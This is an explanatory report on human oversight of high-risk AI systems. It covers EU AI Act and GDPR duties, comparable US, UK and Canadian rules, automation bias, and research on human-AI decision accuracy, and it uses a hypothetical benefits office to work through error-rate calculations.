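# Human oversight and governance of high-risk AI: how they are set up, what they protect, and whether they work

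## What human oversight is and what it is meant to protect

Human oversight of an AI system means that people are assigned to watch what the system does and have the power to correct, overrule or stop it. Legislators and ethics bodies ask for it especially where a system's errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, as when software reads brain scans, ranks job applicants or checks welfare claims. Such systems are called high-risk. In EU law, the term covers the classes of system listed in the AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Governance is the wider set of duties, offices, procedures and outside checks that determine who may use a system, who is accountable for it and who can stop it.

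A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. A software company has sold it a system that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. The company is the provider because it developed the system and put it on the market. The office is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The caseworkers who look at the recommendations are overseers, and they are also reviewers because they check outputs one by one. The claimants are the affected persons.

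### Where the principle comes from

In EU policy, the phrase "human agency and oversight" goes back to the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group. It is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, which also include technical robustness, privacy and transparency. Under this requirement, AI systems should help people make informed decisions and foster their fundamental rights, and there should be "proper oversight mechanisms". The requirement is based on respect for human autonomy, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary lists first among the guidelines' four ethical principles. The expert group thus wanted oversight for the sake of agency, which is people's ability to make and change the decisions that affect them.

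The guidelines were not binding. The group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers in July 2020, and the AI Act later wrote the principle into law. Recital 27, in the Act's preamble, describes human agency and oversight in terms close to the original. It says an AI system should be a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and works in a way that people can control and oversee. Recitals guide interpretation but don't themselves create duties; the binding duty of oversight is in Article 14.

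### Whose agency

PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, quotes the expert group's opening sentence on the requirement, which groups together "the user's agency", fundamental rights and a "democratic, flourishing and equitable society". But the people who use a system, the people whose rights are at stake and the public at large are mostly different people, and their claims can conflict.

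For the professional, agency is the power to decide. A caseworker who thinks a claim deserves payment can pay it, whatever the system recommends. A tool that only makes recommendations leaves this power formally intact but may weaken it in practice. According to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, operators may hold back from overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

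People affected by a decision also need the power to understand and contest it. They do not always know that an automated system has judged them, and the EDPS sees this as an imbalance of power between them and whoever runs the system. A claimant who never learns that a system scored her cannot contest the score, even if the caseworker has complete freedom to depart from it. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a handbook entry on trustworthy AI, gives key importance to the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects.

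Oversight is also meant to protect the public's power to limit what systems may do at all, through legislatures, regulators and other bodies that answer to the public. The EDPS describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise school grades, which left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an External Advisory Group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm and was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. The case is a better example of the public lacking power than of operators lacking authority, which is how the EDPS presents it, because the people without power were outside experts rather than staff operating the system.

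More agency for one party can mean less for another. Caseworkers who freely override the AI system may depart from the criteria the legislature set for benefits, and a claimant's right of appeal means the caseworker's decision is not final.

### A working definition

A more exact account of oversight came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity "with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The activity is deliberate in that somebody has to give named people the role, train them and fit them into the organisation.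 It is often distributed over several people or organisations.

Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a person's presence alone does not ensure. Suppose that the benefits system gets 5% of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, or 500. The reviewers catch and correct 60% of these errors (their detection rate), which removes 300. They also wrongly change 1% of the 9,500 correct recommendations (their false override rate), which adds 95 errors and leaves the office with 295. If their false override rate were 4%, they would add 380 errors and leave the office with 580, more than the system makes alone. At this detection rate, review reduces the number of errors only if the false override rate is below about 3.2%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. A wrongful refusal,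 for example, can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways for oversight to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. In error detection, people find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone. The office with 295 errors did better than the system alone, but it did not reach synergy if its caseworkers would have made only 250 errors without the system.

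Defining oversight in terms of harm leaves open how agency fits in, though the 2019 guidelines put it first. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) also treat risk mitigation as the objective, and at first sight see no inherent conflict between it and aims such as autonomy or accountability. The office with 580 errors suggests that a conflict can arise. Judged by harm alone, the office should stop using human reviewers, but a claimant may still have good reason to want a person to decide her case, or at least to hear her.

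### The loop and the three layers

Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Their simplest example is a tool that looks for acute bleeding in head CT scans, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. The radiologist monitors by comparing the tool's output with the scan and with what she knows about the patient. If the tool marks nothing but she sees a bleed, she assesses the risk, here a delay in urgent treatment, decides to override the tool, and intervenes by changing the report and alerting the clinical team. Her intervention changes the situation, and she continues monitoring.

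Human oversight involves monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and either can fail. To monitor the system, the overseer needs cues, such as a confidence score or a mismatch between output and image, and must receive them in time, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. For example, a radiologist might spot a bleed that the AI system missed but be unable to edit the report.

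She also sees one patient at a time, so she is unlikely to notice if the tool misses bleeds more often in one group of patients or performs worse after the hospital changes scanners. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight, each with its own loop.

| Layer | Who, in the head-CT example | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The tool's output for one patient | Override it, seek a second opinion, escalate at once |
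| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Retrain the model, narrow its use, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse events, departures from approved use | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

The same division matters in the benefits office because each caseworker sees only a small share of the claims. If 20 caseworkers share the 10,000 claims and a software fault causes bad recommendations on 40 of them, each caseworker sees about two of these in a month and has no reason to suspect a pattern, but someone who counts overrides across the office does.

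The scheme is less tidy than the table. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time", but their own radiology example includes periodic audits and responses to incidents, so the phrase can hardly be meant literally. Their layers also consist of roles, and one person can hold more than one. The radiologist, for example, both uses the tool and oversees it in real time. Sterz and colleagues say this double role can undermine oversight. Their example is a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict when the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable.

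### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The 2019 guidelines name three approaches to oversight, and these terms are now common. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. In the benefits office, a caseworker confirms or changes each recommendation before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, people watch the system as it runs and step in when something looks wrong. In Principle's law-firm article *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that a human in command supervises from a higher level and decides when and how to use the system. That person can also decide not to use it, as the director does by keeping disability claims out of the system. The director is in command whether caseworkers review every remaining claim or only monitor the system, so an office can combine command with either of the other approaches.

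The labels describe a person's position in the process but not whether the person can achieve anything in it. A caseworker who has twenty seconds per claim is as much "in the loop" as one who has twenty minutes.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues try to fill this gap with four conditions. They consider an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four.

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot this may take a stop button; for a tool that rates university applications it may be enough that she can disregard the rating. A broken stop button is a mere "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the organisation ignores by default.
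- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what her interventions would bring about. She does not need perfect knowledge.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion removes this freedom, and so can a job like watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, if it is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander.
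- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees university admissions may have power, knowledge and self-control and will use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions together as what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer who cannot change the result, or cannot know that it is wrong, is not morally responsible for it. If an organisation still names her as its safeguard, she becomes someone to blame for errors she could not prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats in this way.

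Some experimental evidence supports the link between choice and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than participants with a meaningful choice. These findings concern how overseers perceive their own responsibility and don't show whether a real choice would have led to fewer crashes.

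Sterz and colleagues say that how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the context, and they acknowledge that they don't settle how much effectiveness is enough. The conditions are still useful because a deployer can check them before a system goes live, when there is no harm to count yet. But checking them can't replace counting harm later, because a caseworker can have time, authority and goodwill and still miss most of the errors.

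### Automation bias and lost practice

One reason for such misses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. A caseworker who accepts everything from the benefits system is right 19 times out of 20, or 39 times out of 40 if the provider halves the error rate. Months without a bad consequence can lead to what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Making a system more reliable can therefore lead people to check it less carefully, an effect that experimenters have looked for among radiologists and others.

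The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if a person signs the decision. Its example is a risk tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove they were biased toward its recommendations, since they should follow correct ones; one would also have to know how often they followed incorrect ones.

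Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can erode the skills people need to oversee it. Designers of industrial plants saw human operators as unreliable and tried to replace them with machines. The operators were left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires cognitive skill. Operators develop and maintain both by doing the work that the machine now does. A once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when the system fails, and the problem is likely to be unusually hard.

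The studies of manual control that Bainbridge cites compare experienced operators, who bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, with novices, who repeatedly overshoot. The idea that experienced operators become like novices when they stop practising goes beyond this comparison. It is plausible for hand skills but less obvious for judgment. Gaube and colleagues think it also applies to work with AI, citing among other work a 2025 observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. How far it applies probably depends on how the work is divided. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the tool's output keeps practising, while a caseworker who opens only the claims that the system flags as doubtful gets the hardest cases and loses the routine ones on which she learned what a normal claim looks like.

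## Finding out what the law requires

The benefits office can largely choose how to divide the work between its caseworkers and the system, but the law sets limits. In the EU, the AI Act governs how a provider builds a high-risk system and how a deployer uses it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. An office can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach the GDPR, because the two laws apply different tests to the caseworker's contribution.

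### Whether a human decision-maker changes the classification

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the office first has to find out whether it has one. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list includes evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or because it helps keep such a product safe.

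The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reject the argument that a provider's system is low-risk because it only advises and a caseworker decides. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a human decision-maker does not change that purpose. In the Commission's view, high-risk systems must have human oversight, and that oversight cannot be a reason for treating them as low-risk.

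Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list if their task is minor enough. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Human involvement can help to show that a task qualifies, but adding a reviewer does not make a major task minor. A tool that shows caseworkers the relevant legal provisions would count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in a particular case would not, because the Commission considers that such a recommendation plays "a decisive role". The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, for instance by using personal data to evaluate their health, reliability or economic situation. The benefits system is not exempt because its task is not minor enough, and it very probably profiles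 people too.

The draft treats employment similarly. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system that affects the terms of someone's work can be high-risk if a human decision-maker relies significantly on its output. Human involvement does not by itself change whether a system is high-risk under the draft, so the text does not support the more lenient reading in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint by Bauer, a compliance consultant. Bauer takes the draft to mean that a reviewer makes no difference if she cannot overturn the output, which suggests that a reviewer who can overturn it might.

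The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them as a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), still describes them as awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy (2026), a software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), an article from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, found no formal timetable, but it probably predates the extension of the comment period because it gives the original June deadline.

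### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems with suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which means the duty starts before any caseworker sees a claim.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether the system is used as intended or misused in ways the provider can reasonably foresee. The paragraph mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot sell an inaccurate system and rely on reviewers to correct its errors.

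Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits office, a built-in measure might be a screen that blocks a refusal until the caseworker has opened the evidence. A measure for the deployer might be to have a second caseworker check every refusal. The provider has to identify both kinds, so its documentation is the first place for a deployer to look.

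Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system, as delivered, must give its overseers "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for a caseworker |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it handles irregular incomes badly, and can see when its refusals suddenly increase |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a long run of correct recommendations may make her check less |
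| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "80%" is the probability of eligibility or the system's confidence in its recommendation |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can pay a claim that the system would refuse |
| Intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state | She can halt it without leaving claims half-processed |

The list covers most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. It includes little about self-control and nothing about intentions, which a provider could hardly guarantee. It also doesn't require a person to approve each output, so a deployer could comply by having people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, if that is enough for the risk.

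Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes the second check from some of the cases that most need it.

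### What the deployer must do

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker who needs her manager's permission for every override arguably lacks that authority. According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an expert article on the medical field, Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, make sure that the input data suit the system's purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights as well.

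The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers and no minimum time per case. If each of the office's 20 caseworkers has 150 hours a month for claims, they can spend an average of 18 minutes on each of the 10,000 claims. Half as many caseworkers could spend only nine. Article 26 does not settle whether nine minutes is enough, but the office would have to explain how it amounts to "necessary support".

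### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include the benefits system, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The oversight duty is unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as at 27 July 2026, marks no amendments to the article.

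The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. But they chose fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

The Act will cover systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, but systems for public authorities must comply either way, by 2 August 2030 according to the Commission's draft guidelines. If the benefits office starts using its system before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply. A private insurer with an equally old system would have no deadline unless the system's design changed significantly.

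### When a decision is "solely automated"

The GDPR already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so the question is whether the caseworker's role keeps the decision from being "solely" automated.

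The Court of Justice took a broad view of automated decisions in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. In the case before the court, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

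Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a deployer can follow Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as automated decisions. On their reading, a final decision counts as automated if it rests decisively on the system's output, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. A decision by a trained caseworker with an override button would therefore still count as automated if the system's recommendation settles the claim in practice.

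It is less certain that the judgment reaches that far. In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another made the decision, and the court was partly concerned that the applicant might otherwise be unable to hold either to account. The benefits office does both, so a claimant already knows whom to hold to account. As with the Durham police tool, frequent agreement with the recommendations does not prove that caseworkers rely on them heavily. Better evidence would be whether caseworkers form their own view before accepting a recommendation.

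Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not specify how much time or authority a reviewer needs, or what evidence they must examine, but ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

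The UK test also has different consequences, because the Act generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. If the reviewer's part in a decision was not meaningful, the organisation must therefore provide these safeguards, but in most cases that does not make the decision unlawful. The Act keeps tighter restrictions for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data, so if the benefits office were in the UK, it would need to take more care with disability claims than with ordinary ones.

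### Rules in the United States and Canada

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies but not for private companies. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the Commission's draft, this applies even if a human oversees the system. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide human oversight, in a form they judge suitable, and give people a way to appeal. If an agency cannot meet these requirements, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

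Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score puts the department's automated system on one of four levels. Level I is for decisions whose effects are brief and reversible, and level IV for those whose effects are irreversible and perpetual. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

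Under this scheme, a department knows before it deploys a system whether a person has to decide, whereas a deployer under the AI Act has to work out what is "commensurate" with the risk. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a single answer can move a system between level II and level III. If wrongful refusals can cause people to lose their homes, the benefits system might well belong at level III. Even then, a caseworker with twenty seconds per claim would formally satisfy the rule.

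In September 2026, California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. As with Article 22, how much such a ban protects workers depends on how much a manager has to do before the decision counts as human.

### Awareness of automation bias and its causes

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They object that it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias and does little about its causes. The provider controls some of these causes, including the interface and how it presents information, but workload, training, accountability and the social environment are mostly up to the deployer. A provider could put a warning in the manual and consider its duty done, and the deployer could then double each caseworker's claims.

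Laux and Ruschemeier think the law already allows a stricter reading. They argue that because Article 14 calls for effective oversight, providers should have to take measures that make automation bias less likely. They add that deployers should share this duty as far as they control the causes, since the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 must be read together with Article 14. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it, and the wording also fits a weaker duty to inform.

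Even the stricter duty would be hard to enforce. One wrongly refused claim cannot show that the caseworker relied too much on the system, because she might have made the same mistake without it. Proving over-reliance usually requires many decisions and some agreement on what the right outcomes were. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as implausibly short intervals between decisions. Bauer similarly argues that Article 14 as a whole requires a capability, but a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as a training record. As evidence that this gap matters, he cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows how serious the bias can be, but showing that awareness fails as a remedy would require comparing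 clinicians who had received a warning with clinicians who had not.

The Act's caution may also be justified, because psychologists do not fully understand what causes automation bias in work with AI, and measures against it can make people distrust correct outputs. If a strongly worded warning raised the caseworkers' detection rate from 60% to 70%, they would catch 50 more of the system's 500 errors. But if it also raised their false override rate from 1% to 2%, they would wrongly override 95 more correct recommendations, and the monthly total of errors would rise from 295 to 340.

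Technical standards could cover the causes of automation bias in more detail than the Act does, and experts can revise them as research advances. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on the bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, though they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost of doing so for every high-risk system. The standards matter legally because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

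No harmonised standard for human oversight exists yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body, DIN, published it in August 2026 and opened it for public comment until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Deployers may still come across advice to wait for EN 18229-1, which VDE described in February 2026 as a forthcoming standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 now covers only logging and is unpublished, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*.

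The new draft may not address all the causes Laux and Ruschemeier have in mind. According to DIN, it is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, while deployers control workload and staffing. The draft could still influence both indirectly, because deployers have to follow the instructions for use that providers write. The provider of the benefits system could, for example, set a maximum number of claims per caseworker per hour, but it would have little commercial reason to do so if its customers buy the system to save staff time.

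## Deciding which decisions people should make or check

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies which of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claims a caseworker should check. Checking all of them can add more errors than it removes, as in the earlier case of 580 errors. The number of wrong overrides caseworkers can make before checking adds errors overall depends on the system's error rate and the caseworkers' detection rate.

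### The error rate after review

Write e for the system's error rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false override rate. A reviewed claim can end up wrong in two ways. Either the system errs and the reviewer misses it, which happens in a share e(1 − d) of all claims, or the system is right and the reviewer changes the result, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore

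e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If an AI system gets a share e of decisions wrong, human review can correct some of those errors but can also introduce new ones. When reviewers correct a share d of the wrong decisions and wrongly change a share f of the right ones, review lowers the error rate by ed and raises it by (1 − e)f. It therefore reduces errors overall only if f is below ed/(1 − e).

Suppose the caseworkers are more rushed than the ones who cut the office's errors from 500 to 295. They catch 40% of the system's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct recommendations. They correct 200 of the 500 errors and miss 300, but they also wrongly change 285 of the 9,500 correct recommendations. The office ends the month with 585 errors, 85 more than if nobody had checked the recommendations. With these values of e and d, the limit for f is about 2.1%. The system makes 19 correct recommendations for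 every wrong one, so wrongly changing even 3% of the correct ones adds more errors than the caseworkers remove.

A better system makes the test harder to pass. If the provider halves the error rate to 2.5%, the limit for f falls to about 1.0%, and the same caseworkers would turn 250 errors into about 443. They might do worse still, because d may not stay at 40% when e falls. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, reports that stricter settings reduced an algorithm's false matches but made the remaining ones harder for people to spot. Even untrained reviewers removed a significant share of the false matches, so review still helped. But how many they caught varied between algorithms of comparable accuracy, so an office can't assume a detection rate measured with one product will hold for the next.

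The formula also assumes that changing a wrong recommendation always corrects it. This is true when the decision is whether to pay a claim, but not always when it is how much to pay, because a caseworker can replace one wrong figure with another. The office also has to measure d and f, for instance by placing known errors among real claims, because it can't work out either from the number of overrides.

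### When some errors do more harm

The rise from 500 to 585 errors counts against review only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose a missed system error does three times the harm of a wrong override. This could be true if the system mostly errs by refusing people who are entitled to benefits, while caseworkers who overrule it mostly err by paying people who are not. Without review, the 500 errors do 1,500 units of harm. With review, the 300 missed errors do 900 units and the 285 wrong overrides do 285, so review reduces the total harm to 1,185 units even though it increases the number of errors.

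If a missed error does w times the harm of a wrong override, the limit for f becomes w × ed/(1 − e). If w is 3, the rushed caseworkers could wrongly override up to 6.3% of the correct recommendations before review did more harm than good. At their actual rates, review breaks even when w is about 1.4.

The weight w is a value judgment, and an office should choose it before seeing the results, because otherwise it can justify almost any arrangement. The weight can also fall below 1. If caseworkers under pressure to save money mostly use their overrides to turn payments into refusals, the wrong overrides do the greater harm, and review is worse than it looks from the plain count.

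### What happens when people have the last word

The office's rates are invented, and real reviewers might do better. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

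In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). A caseworker who chooses between paying and refusing is doing this kind of task. The combinations did better than either alone in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19), but that gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

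Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice, still below the AI's own accuracy. Participants classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

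This is a problem for the usual case for oversight, because organisations tend to buy a system when they expect it to outperform their staff, and a final human decision tended to make results worse when the system did outperform them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial with a similar result. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92%.

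The averages don't translate directly into advice for an office. Results varied enormously between experiments, most of the tasks were artificial, and average accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each error does. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the finding applies mostly to that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is so wide that the result is hardly evidence of a benefit. An office also can't identify "the better of the two" without measuring both, and few offices have measured their staff without the system.

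In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in their earlier review. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Dividing the labour between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures, although the researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

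This review calls for some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent from a different model family agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30. The negative result shrank to −0.20 when outlying experiments were excluded.

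Evidence from courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges who saw a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none. In another study it covers, some judges outperformed the algorithm. If an office can identify which of its caseworkers outperform its algorithm, it has a reason to let those caseworkers make the final decision.

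People might also be more willing to use a good system if they can change its output, which could raise overall accuracy even if some of their changes are mistaken. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested how being able to adjust advice affects uptake and accuracy. They asked 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students, to use short profiles to predict how American high-school students had scored in a maths test. Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave nearly identical advice, and participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, and the other could adjust it.

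Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit its advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust recommendations with larger errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did, so a reviewer who behaved this way would help least with the recommendations that most need correcting.

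However, the participants saw the same profile that the model used and got no feedback, so they had nothing to correct the model with, whereas a caseworker can telephone the claimant. Sele and Chugunova write in a summary of the study that the trade-off probably depends on the system's reliability and on the reviewer's expertise and access to the underlying information. The extra uptake also could not have improved accuracy, because the alternative was equally good advice from a person. If caseworkers ignore a system that is much better than they are, getting them to use it could be worth some bad overrides.

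### Comparing the arrangements

The benefits office has more options than reviewing every decision or none. The table gives the expected monthly errors for several arrangements, and the resulting harm if a missed system error counts three times as much as a wrong override.

| Arrangement | Errors | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | 500 | 1,500 |
| A caseworker approves every claim | 585 | 1,185 |
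| A caseworker reviews the 2,000 least certain claims | 371 | 1,011 |
| Two caseworkers review every claim, and either can override | 741 | 1,101 |
| Two caseworkers review every claim, and both must agree to override | 429 | 1,269 |
| Auditors check 400 random claims afterwards | 480 | 1,440 |
| Caseworkers decide without the system | Depends on their own error rate | Depends on their own errors |

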